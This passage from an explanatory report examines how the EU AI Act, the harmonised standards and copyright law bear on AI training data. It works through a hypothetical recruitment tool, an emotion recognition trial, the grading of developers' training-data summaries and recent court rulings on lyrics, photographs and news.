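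The rule covers only failures of training data, so a provider whose system is refused for failing on accuracy or human oversight has no automatic duty to retrain it. The rule also does not define retraining. A provider could argue that fine-tuning on corrected data is enough, while a notified body might insist on retraining from scratch because the flawed data had shaped the whole model. This disagreement would matter most for models that take months to train.

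The rule also has no equivalent in Annex VI. A provider that finds its data inadequate during self-assessment can't lawfully declare conformity, and would probably have to retrain to fix the problem. But the provider makes that judgement itself, and nobody issues a refusal.

### A recruitment tool built on an American model

Suppose a firm in Lyon builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It uses a general-purpose model from an American developer, which lets customers fine-tune the model online but does not give them its parameters. The firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 past applications, each labelled with whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. It sets aside other applications for validation and testing. As the provider of a recruitment tool, the firm must meet all the duties that apply to providers of high-risk systems.

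| What shaped the tool | Can the firm inspect it? | What must the firm do? |
|---|---|---|
| Past applications and recruiters' decisions | Yes | Meet Article 10 |
| Validation and testing data | Yes | Meet Article 10 |
| The American developer's training data | Only what the developer discloses | Unsettled |
| The reward the developer used | Only what the developer discloses | No direct duty |
| The firm's changes to the model | Yes | Document them |

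The firm's own data could easily fail. For example, recruiters might have invited 6,000 of the 30,000 men who applied (20%) but only 2,400 of the 20,000 women (12%). If differences in qualifications do not explain the gap, the labels are biased, and a tool trained to predict them will probably learn to prefer men. The firm must look for such bias and take suitable measures. It might remove the worst data, reweight the examples or train the tool to predict something else, such as later job performance.

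Checking for ethnic bias is harder because ethnicity is sensitive personal data. Under Article 4a, the firm may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must protect the data, delete them afterwards and keep other parties from accessing them. The last condition could be hard to meet if the tool runs on the American developer's servers, since testing it might require the firm to send the data there.

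It is unclear whether Article 10 also covers the data used to train the American model. Article 3(29) defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Most of the tool's parameters were set when the developer trained the model on web pages and books, so on a broad reading these are training data and the firm is responsible for them. But the firm has no way to check whether trillions of tokens are representative for recruitment.

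Article 10 seems more workable if read more narrowly, as covering only the data used to turn the general model into a recruitment tool. Its quality standard depends on the system's intended purpose, and the developer did not collect its data for recruitment. Annex IV also treats pre-trained systems from third parties as something the provider uses, since it calls for a description of how the provider "used, integrated or modified" them.

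Under Article 10(6), though, if developing a system does not involve training a model, the data rules apply only to the testing data. This makes the narrow reading awkward, because the Lyon firm could skip fine-tuning, simply instruct the American model to rank applicants, and have no duties under Article 10 for any training data, even though the model might have learned biases from the web. The firm would still have to test the tool on suitable data and deal with the risks it found.

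The Act tries to close part of this gap through contracts. Under Article 25(4), the firm and the developer must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and a breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the article does not specifically require the developer to give access to its training data, and a small firm has little bargaining power. The developer could also refuse to supply its model for use in recruitment. As the provider of a general-purpose model, the developer must also disclose some information.

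Recruitment falls under internal control, so no notified body examines the tool and the retraining rule does not apply. A national authority could investigate later. If it could not finish because it lacked information about the American model, it could ask the AI Office under Article 75(3) to obtain it.

If the American developer itself sold the recruitment tool, Article 10 would apply to the company that held all the data and could change them. The developer would still carry out its own conformity assessment, but under the 2026 amendments the AI Office, rather than national authorities, would supervise the tool.

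### A trial with an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out an assessment on one type of high-risk system, emotion recognition. They rebuilt the model used in RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expressions. They assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers six aspects of trustworthy AI, but examined only reliability and fairness. They then improved the model and assessed it again.

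The original model had an accuracy of about 54% in choosing between anger, fear, calm and surprise. Further tests showed that it was close to guessing, with an average confidence of about 27% when four equally likely answers would give 25%. The researchers also measured entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The model scored 1.38, and the maximum for four classes is log 4, or about 1.386. The images also came with no information on the age, sex or race of the people shown, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

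The assessment led the team to change the training objective as well as the data. They added a third image collection, used software to label each face by sex, race and age group, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They also enlarged the model from about 1,700 parameters to over 300,000 and replaced the loss function with one that gave more weight to rarer emotions.

| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
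|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not assessed | 45.6% |

The improved model passed, but this depended heavily on the researchers' own judgements, each of which a strict outside assessor could have disputed. They set a minimum accuracy of 60%, a figure that does not come from the Act. They accepted a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups. They also accepted the poor result for people over 70, because they could not find more data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They treated higher confidence as a sign of reliability, although a model with 79% confidence and 68% accuracy may be overconfident.

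Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise does not amount to legal compliance, partly because the harmonised standards were unfinished. Without those standards or common specifications, the provider of an emotion recognition system could not use self-assessment and would have to go to a notified body. The trial is still useful evidence that assessment can change training when the developer controls the whole system and wants to improve it. The team's earlier attempt, on the original software, produced only a list of faults because nobody was maintaining that software.

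### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not define that level. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) compares this requirement with how developers evaluate models in practice and identifies four choices they must make: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

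The main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose developers test two detectors on 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma. Detector A always answers "no melanoma". Detector B finds 18 of the 20 cases but wrongly flags 500 healthy people.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are correct | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Share of melanomas found | 0% | 90% |
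| Share of warnings that are correct | No warnings | 3.5% |

Detector A is useless but has the higher accuracy in the ordinary statistical sense. One solution is to count a missed melanoma as U times as bad as a false alarm. Detector A's weighted errors then total 20U and Detector B's total 2U + 500, so B is better if U is greater than about 28. According to the study, even using such a number is ethically controversial, since it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

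The right threshold also depends on the use. A detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, according to the study, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. The choice of test data can also hide problems. A test set with the right proportions of women and of Black patients may still contain too few Black women to show how well the system works for them.

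Annex IV requires providers to explain why their performance measures are appropriate and to report accuracy for the groups the system is meant for. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe which measure to use in a given context. They expect the coming harmonised standards to deal mainly with procedure and leave the hardest choices to providers.

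A melanoma detector would probably need an outside assessment as a medical device, so a notified body could challenge those choices before sale. The Lyon firm would make its choices without that check. It could measure accuracy by how often its tool agreed with past recruiters, but then a tool that had learned the recruiters' bias would score well. The duty to examine its data for bias should prevent this, but the firm would also decide whether it had met that duty.

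## Do technical standards say how a model must be trained?

A company such as the recruitment firm in Lyon must work out what "sufficiently representative" data and "an appropriate level of accuracy" mean for its own product. In other branches of product law, harmonised standards supply much of this detail. For AI, the EU appears to have cited only one standard so far, which covers how a company organises its work and doesn't specify the properties its training data must have.

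### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

The process starts when the Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 European countries. The Commission made its first request on AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It issued a new request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to Council of the EU slides. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

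The European Commission sees each draft before the public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. A draft needs support from enough national bodies, representing a large enough share of the population. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies usually vote again. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal.

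Citation creates the presumption of compliance, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standard and show compliance in another way, and an authority may still prove that a product built to the standard breaks the law. But companies have good reason to follow standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, for *European AI Standards* (2025), which describes harmonised standards as the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

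The first AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, went to public enquiry in late 2025 and failed on both voting criteria, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to deal with disputed ones. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was almost three and a half years after the first request.

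### Who writes the standards

In spring 2025, JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants. Experts normally join through a national standards body, so an American developer can take part if, for example, it has an office in a country whose standards body nominates one of its employees. Foreign companies can also take part indirectly, because JTC 21 can adopt standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, whose members include the United States and China. JTC 21 is developing its standard on system logs jointly with ISO and IEC, which are leading the work.

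Official records do not show how many of the 195 work for foreign developers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission had told the group that participants receive the committee's minutes and membership list, but that it could not share the minutes with the public because of data protection and copyright. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge the foreign developers' influence on the drafts.

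Taking part is also expensive. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford it. Unions can influence votes only through the 34 national bodies, and they do not have enough experts to send one to each. They have a formal right to give an opinion on a draft, but describe it as having "limited teeth".

### One citation and four drafts

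Five standards matter most for training. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | State in late 2026 | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Cited in October | Documented processes |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Public enquiry held | Risk criteria that the provider sets |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance (Article 10) | In development | Data processes and measurements |
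| prEN 18283 | Bias (Article 10) | In development | Assessment and treatment of bias |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development | A framework for assessments |

The risk management draft is the furthest along of the four. A 12-week ballot on it opened on 7 May 2026, according to *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The working group on data and bias aimed to have its two drafts ready for the Commission by 15 June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development, along with the conformity assessment draft.

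A provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to comply with Article 17 on quality management, but not with Article 10 on training data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were available, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules could start to apply in December 2027 without a data standard.

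### What the quality management standard requires

The October 2025 public draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), suggests a more modest effect on training than the claim that "This standard changes everything," which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) made when the standard was published. However, the committee may have changed some clauses after the enquiry.

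Clause 8.5 of the draft requires the provider to "define, document and implement data management processes" in proportion to the system's risk. The list of operations these processes must cover largely repeats Article 17 of the Act. The provider must also define how it sets data requirements, plans and prepares its data, and disposes of data it no longer uses. A provider could satisfy every item with poor data, as long as it had suitable procedures and followed them.

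The clauses on design are somewhat stricter. Before marketing a system, the provider must translate its legal duties into "explicit features" that developers can use, including features for accuracy and data governance. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous and possible to check, and the provider must then test the system against them. None of these clauses sets a rule for the loss function or the reward.

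Numbers do appear in clause 8.4, which requires test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. But the provider picks the limits. Suppose the Lyon firm's tool recommends 20% of male applicants and 12% of equally qualified women for interview. The women's rate is 60% of the men's:

12% ÷ 20% = 0.6.

If the firm's test plan requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the tool fails and the firm has to change it, perhaps by retraining. If the plan requires only 0.5, the same tool passes. An auditor could object that the lower limit does not reflect the Act's rules on discrimination, but would have to base that objection on the Act, because the draft sets no figure.

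In an example, the same draft describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" when developing a system to recruit or manage workers. But the clause itself only recommends that providers "should consider" consultation, and in standards "should" is weaker than "shall".

### Measuring data and bias

The data standard will probably come closer to regulating training. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft defines "metrics and methodology" for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. A provider would then have to measure its data as well as describe how it handles them. By contrast, an existing international standard on data quality "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024).

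*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft as of June 2025. Davenport, a University of Bath academic, leads the working group responsible for it. The draft had separate chapters on raw data and on annotations (labels), each covering deliberate poisoning and the removal of bias. Another chapter covered the use of data in AI, especially whether test data are independent of the training data in meaning, because a model can score well on test questions that merely reword its training examples. The outline lists methods and processes but no minimum scores.

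The bias standard could also affect the training objective. Its scope includes bias from "algorithm design choices" as well as from data, according to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. The loss function is one such choice, so a provider might have to consider whether its loss function makes the system perform worse for a minority group. But the scope covers bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their specification of the system, so a company's own specification would help determine what it has to correct. The scope's reference to the AI Act should stop a provider from specifying unlawful discrimination as acceptable, though it would not settle cases where the law is unclear.

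For risk management, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to BSI, the British standards body.

### Why the provider chooses the limits

Part of the reason is that the standards have to serve very different products. A missed melanoma and a wrongly rejected job application are not comparable errors, so no single accuracy figure would suit both. A committee could write separate standards for each use, but JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general ones.

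Bias is harder still, because reasonable measures of it can conflict. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 300 suitable people in the first and 200 in the second. An error-free tool would recommend 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. It would pass a test that compares error rates but fail one that requires equal recommendation rates. To pass the second test while still recommending 500 people, it would have to recommend 250 from each group, rejecting at least 50 suitable people in the first and recommending at least 50 unsuitable people in the second. Statistics can show the consequences of each choice, but cannot determine which one a society should prefer.

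The committee has also admitted that it lacks some of the necessary knowledge. Davenport's outline of the bias standard included a section on measures of bias with the note "help welcomed". He gave two reasons why the working group was not standardising the rule on using sensitive personal data to find bias. The rule permits this use but does not require it, and the group lacked both earlier work to draw on and "specific knowledge in the committee". In particular, he asked how anyone could standardise the legal phrase "strictly necessary".

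### Are process standards enough?

Critics doubt that a standards body should make these choices. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the *Internet Policy Review*, argues that the Act in effect outsources many difficult normative questions, including how to assess and reduce bias. Parliament and the Council are accountable to voters for how much unequal treatment the law tolerates, while JTC 21 is a committee of experts whose minutes the public cannot read. The unions' difficulty in taking part strengthens this objection, since recruitment systems will affect many of the people they represent.

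The draft standards avoid part of the legitimacy problem by not setting limits, but this leaves the decision to the provider, which has a commercial interest in it. If a committee of experts lacks the legitimacy to decide how much bias is acceptable in recruitment, a company selling recruitment software has even less. The Commission could adopt common specifications instead, and the Ombudsman asked whether it would do so if the standards proved deficient.

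Defenders of process standards can point to medical devices, whose makers commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard that applies to products as different as syringes and scanners. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, describe ISO 13485 as the nearest model for the parts of EN 18286 that deal with products. Written procedures help a company notice mistakes and trace faults to their source, and they give inspectors something to check. Fixed limits, by contrast, can become outdated or turn into targets that companies meet without making their products safer.

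The comparison supports EN 18286 as one part of a system. It is a weaker argument for having no limits anywhere, because medical devices must also meet more specific standards, such as those limiting the current that electrical equipment may leak into a patient. Notified bodies also assess the riskier devices, whereas the Lyon firm assesses itself. A process standard works best when somebody else has defined what counts as a failure, and nobody has yet done that for bias in AI.

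### No harmonised standard for general-purpose models

All five standards in the table concern AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and no request for one appears to be public. The European Commission based its 2025 request on the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems, and none of the main JTC 21 projects on Luxembourg's list is specifically about the duties of general-purpose model providers in Chapter V. Until a standard exists, providers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

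An American developer could still voluntarily apply EN 18286 to its general-purpose models, since the October 2025 draft is meant for providers "irrespective of size, nature or location". Naderi and colleagues, who work for BSI, examined how well the standard suits providers outside the high-risk category. They judged about 47% of its clauses fully usable, 37% usable with reinterpretation, and 16% largely without content where the high-risk duties don't apply. They concluded that such a provider could use the standard as a management tool but not to demonstrate conformity with the Act.

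## What must developers of general-purpose models do about training data?

Chapter V has no counterpart to Article 10, so it does not require a company that trains a general-purpose model to use data that is representative, complete or free of errors. Article 53 requires the company to keep records about its training data, publish a summary of that data and adopt a copyright policy, but only the copyright policy can require it to leave any data out.

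| Duty in Article 53 | Who receives the information | Does it force a change in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | No |
| Summary of training content | The public | No |
| Copyright policy | The AI Office, if it asks | Yes, where rightholders have opted out |

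### Records for the AI Office and for customers

Under Annex XI, the provider must record the type and origin of its data, the number of data points and their main characteristics. It must also describe how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The annex sets no standard for this work, so a provider with a crude filter complies if it describes the filter accurately. The authorities must keep the records confidential, so competitors and copyright owners do not see them.

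Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version under Annex XII. The recruitment firm in Lyon would learn what types of data its American supplier used, where they came from and how the supplier curated them. That might help the firm decide what to test for, but it would not let the firm inspect the data.

The Future of Life Institute explains that providers of free and open-source models need not prepare either document unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary and adopt the copyright policy.

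Most companies that merely adapt somebody else's model also escape these duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the Lyon firm fine-tuned Alder, the invented model with 400 billion parameters, on 50,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each:

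C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 1.2 × 10²⁰.

A third of Alder's training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the firm would be at a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

### The summary template

The public summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, especially copyright owners, enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive" but not technically detailed, a compromise between those owners' interests and the protection of developers' trade secrets. Providers must use the three-part form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

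| Part | Field | What the provider enters |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider | Name, contact details and EU representative |
| | Model | Name and version, any model it builds on, and date of release in the EU |
| | Data size | A size band for each type of data |
| | Other characteristics | Kinds of content, languages and latest collection date |
| Data sources | Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a description of the rest |
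| | Private datasets | Whether rightholders licensed any data, and a description of other private data |
| | Scraped websites | Crawlers and their behaviour, collection period, kinds of site and the largest domains |
| | User data | Whether the provider used conversations with its models or data from its other services |
| | Synthetic data | Whether AI models generated any of the data, and which models |
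| | Other sources | A description |
| Data processing | Copyright | Whether the provider signed the Code of Practice, and how it respects opt-outs |
| | Illegal content | Measures to remove material such as child abuse images |

The size bands are broad. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Two models could both fall in the middle band even if one was trained on thousands of times as much text as the other.

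A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. If a developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, it must name those with more than 300 billion. It could cover a collection of 200,000 pirated books with a general description, because at 130,000 tokens each, the books total 26 billion tokens.

For scraped websites, the provider must list the top 10% of domains, measured by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a crawler collected text from 20 million domains, a large company would have to list 2 million of them and a small one 1,000. The longer list would probably include a newspaper's site but not a small blog.

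None of these fields restricts what a developer may use for training. A provider that admitted to training on a pirated library would meet this duty, though it would also give the copyright holders useful evidence.

### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an opinion piece from December 2025, found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models, although all were released after the duty began to apply. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data alongside the models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 Tech Policy Press article, reviewed five summaries, several from open-source developers, and failed only Microsoft's, for its Phi model.

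The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. Developers also released many new models in those months, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines had some effect.

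The lab has graded 64 of the 80, once for transparency and once for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias (France) | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
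| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D to D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The grades reflect the lab's reading of the Act and the Commission's notice, and a D is not a finding that a company broke the law. But some of the faults are plain omissions. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it scraped, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which edition, so nobody could look up the pages. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers. The lab also criticised vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

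The best grades went mostly to small European projects. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative built their models largely from open data, so they had little reason to conceal their sources. The correlation between good data practices and good summaries therefore doesn't show that the template improved anyone's data. A company facing copyright suits has a reason to be vague, and the lab noted that the summaries listed none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

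The lab also found no summary for 46 models that it believes need one. Fourteen of these are from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. It found no summaries at all from IBM, ServiceNow, Writer or the Italian company Almawave. Some of the 46 models may not need a separate summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that one document might be enough if Luna is the base model for Sol. The lab may also have missed some summaries. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act* points out that they are hard to find, since developers publish them on their own sites and there is no single registry.

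In August, the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since appeared on its list, but Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Moonshot have not. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has pressed providers that published nothing to be more transparent.

### How a website can opt out

The duty to have a copyright policy is the only one in Article 53 that can change what a dataset contains. It depends on the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 of the directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends), unless the rightholder has reserved this use. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Scientific research organisations have a separate exception that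 rightholders cannot opt out of.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect these reservations. Website owners usually express them in a small text file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may not visit the site and the pages they must avoid. A crawler that follows the file skips those pages, so the developer's dataset is smaller.

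The opt-out has weaknesses. An owner who wants to block one company's crawler has to know its name, so it matters when the summaries leave crawler names out. An opt-out added today does not affect a copy that a developer made last year. A photographer who blocks crawlers on her own site cannot block them on a magazine's site that shows the same picture. The law firm Hannes Snellman describes the opt-out as still ambiguous legally and in practice. For instance, a modern language model can easily understand a sentence in a website's terms of use, but whether that makes the sentence machine-readable is open to dispute.

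The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice turns the duty into five commitments. A signatory must:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put somebody in charge of it
- crawl only lawfully accessible material, which means not bypassing paywalls and avoiding sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial-scale infringers
- follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
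- take technical measures to stop its model from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in its terms
- name a contact for rightholders and handle their complaints

The second and third commitments limit what goes into the training data, but they cover only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. Under an earlier draft, signatories were also asked to make some checks on datasets compiled by others, but the final version dropped this. A developer that downloads a scraped dataset still needs a policy that complies with EU law, but the Code gives little guidance on what the developer should check.

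When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the duty in Article 53 and must show in some other way that they meet it.

### Does it matter where the training took place?

Most of the copying for the largest models happens outside the EU. Under Recital 106 of the Act, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have the copyright policy, regardless of where the copying took place. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the recital's stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere.

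Copyright law is normally territorial, so each country's law governs the copying done there. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) points out that the Act, by contrast, regulates any model offered to users in the EU and is also meant to reach training abroad. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

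Suppose the Californian company that made Alder copied a Polish newspaper's website onto servers in Oregon, although the newspaper had opted out. Whether the copying was lawful depends on American law, under which the EU opt-out has no force. If the company then offers Alder in Poland, the newspaper would struggle to sue over the training under Polish copyright law, because the company copied nothing in Poland.

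The Commission could still act under the AI Act if Recital 106 is right. On this reading, the copyright policy is a condition for selling a product, much like the rules on toys, so a company may ignore opt-outs when it trains a model in Oregon, as long as it does not sell that model in Europe.

*All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that this condition appears only in a recital and that Article 53 itself does not mention training abroad. The company could argue that its policy only has to "comply with Union law", and that Union copyright law has no rule about copying in Oregon. The Commission could reply that the article specifically requires providers to respect opt-outs. If that requirement applied only to crawling within the EU, it would have little effect on most of the leading developers, whom the lawmakers clearly had in mind.

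The Commission probably has the better argument about its powers, since the duty falls on whoever sells the model and product law routinely sets conditions on goods made abroad. But the recital gives the newspaper no new right to sue. The newspaper would have to rely on the AI Office, which can ask whether the company has a credible copyright policy and follows it. Under Recital 108, the office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, so it is not supposed to decide whether the company lawfully copied a particular article.

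### Lyrics, photographs and news

Courts have begun to decide how copyright law applies to trained models. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that OpenAI had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, brought the case. OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that storing the lyrics as parameter values rather than readable text made no difference, and that the mining exception covers copying to prepare and analyse data but not lasting copies inside the model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics that the chatbot produced. The ruling was open to appeal.

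A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still objected to the import of the finished model, arguing that the model was an "infringing copy" because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty did not claim that the model contained its photographs. The judge rejected the argument, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce any works is not a copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over generated images that carried its watermarks. The judge later allowed it to appeal on the copyright point.

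The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics almost verbatim, while Getty did not argue that its pictures were in the model. Neither judgment binds the other country's courts, but they have opposite consequences for a model trained abroad. If a model contains copies of protected works, as the court found in GEMA, a company that stores it on a server in Germany is copying those works in Germany, wherever the training took place. National copyright law would then apply to the model even without Recital 106. Under the reasoning in Getty, national copyright law would largely not cover training done abroad.

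The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them through the Gemini chatbot. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice held a hearing in March 2026 and was still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

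On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that they decline to answer the training questions. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he gave two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publishers' special right covers. He added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. The European Copyright Society, an association of scholars, had also urged the Court to be cautious.

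Szpunar was stricter about answers based on articles that the chatbot retrieves live from the web. Such answers may infringe if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Bare facts remain free to use. A developer could address both problems by changing how the chatbot retrieves and presents news, without changing the training.

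The opinion does not bind the judges. If they follow it, they will not rule on training, and the question will stay open until another case. If a later judgment adopted Szpunar's view of the mining exception, training would generally be lawful unless the rightholder had opted out or the developer lacked lawful access.

### When the model already exists

A developer that finds unlawfully copied works in its training data can delete the files, but the model's parameters will still reflect the works. It can also add a filter that blocks outputs resembling the works, try to make the model unlearn them through further training, although traces may remain, or train a new model without them. With the figures used earlier, retraining Alder would take about 20 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $40 million before counting staff and delay, so buying a licence may well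 be cheaper.

A court's order would depend on which copy is unlawful. If the model itself is an unlawful copy, as in Munich, a filter does not remove that copy, and the developer would need to remove the lyrics, license them or stop using the model in that country. EU intellectual property law also lets courts order the recall or destruction of infringing goods if this is proportionate. A judge might hesitate to order the destruction of a large model over nine authors' lyrics when damages and a licence could be an adequate remedy. If only the original copying was unlawful, the claimant can mainly expect damages, and the developer may be able to keep the model.

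Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to take "appropriate measures" to comply with Article 53, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can impose fines. But Chapter V has no equivalent of the rule in Annex VII that a high-risk system with inadequate training data must be retrained. A provider that breached the copyright duty would probably have to fix its policy and its crawlers, which would affect its next model. Ordering it to retrain the current one would be a bold use of the general power to require "appropriate measures", particularly since the AI Office is not supposed to assess individual works.

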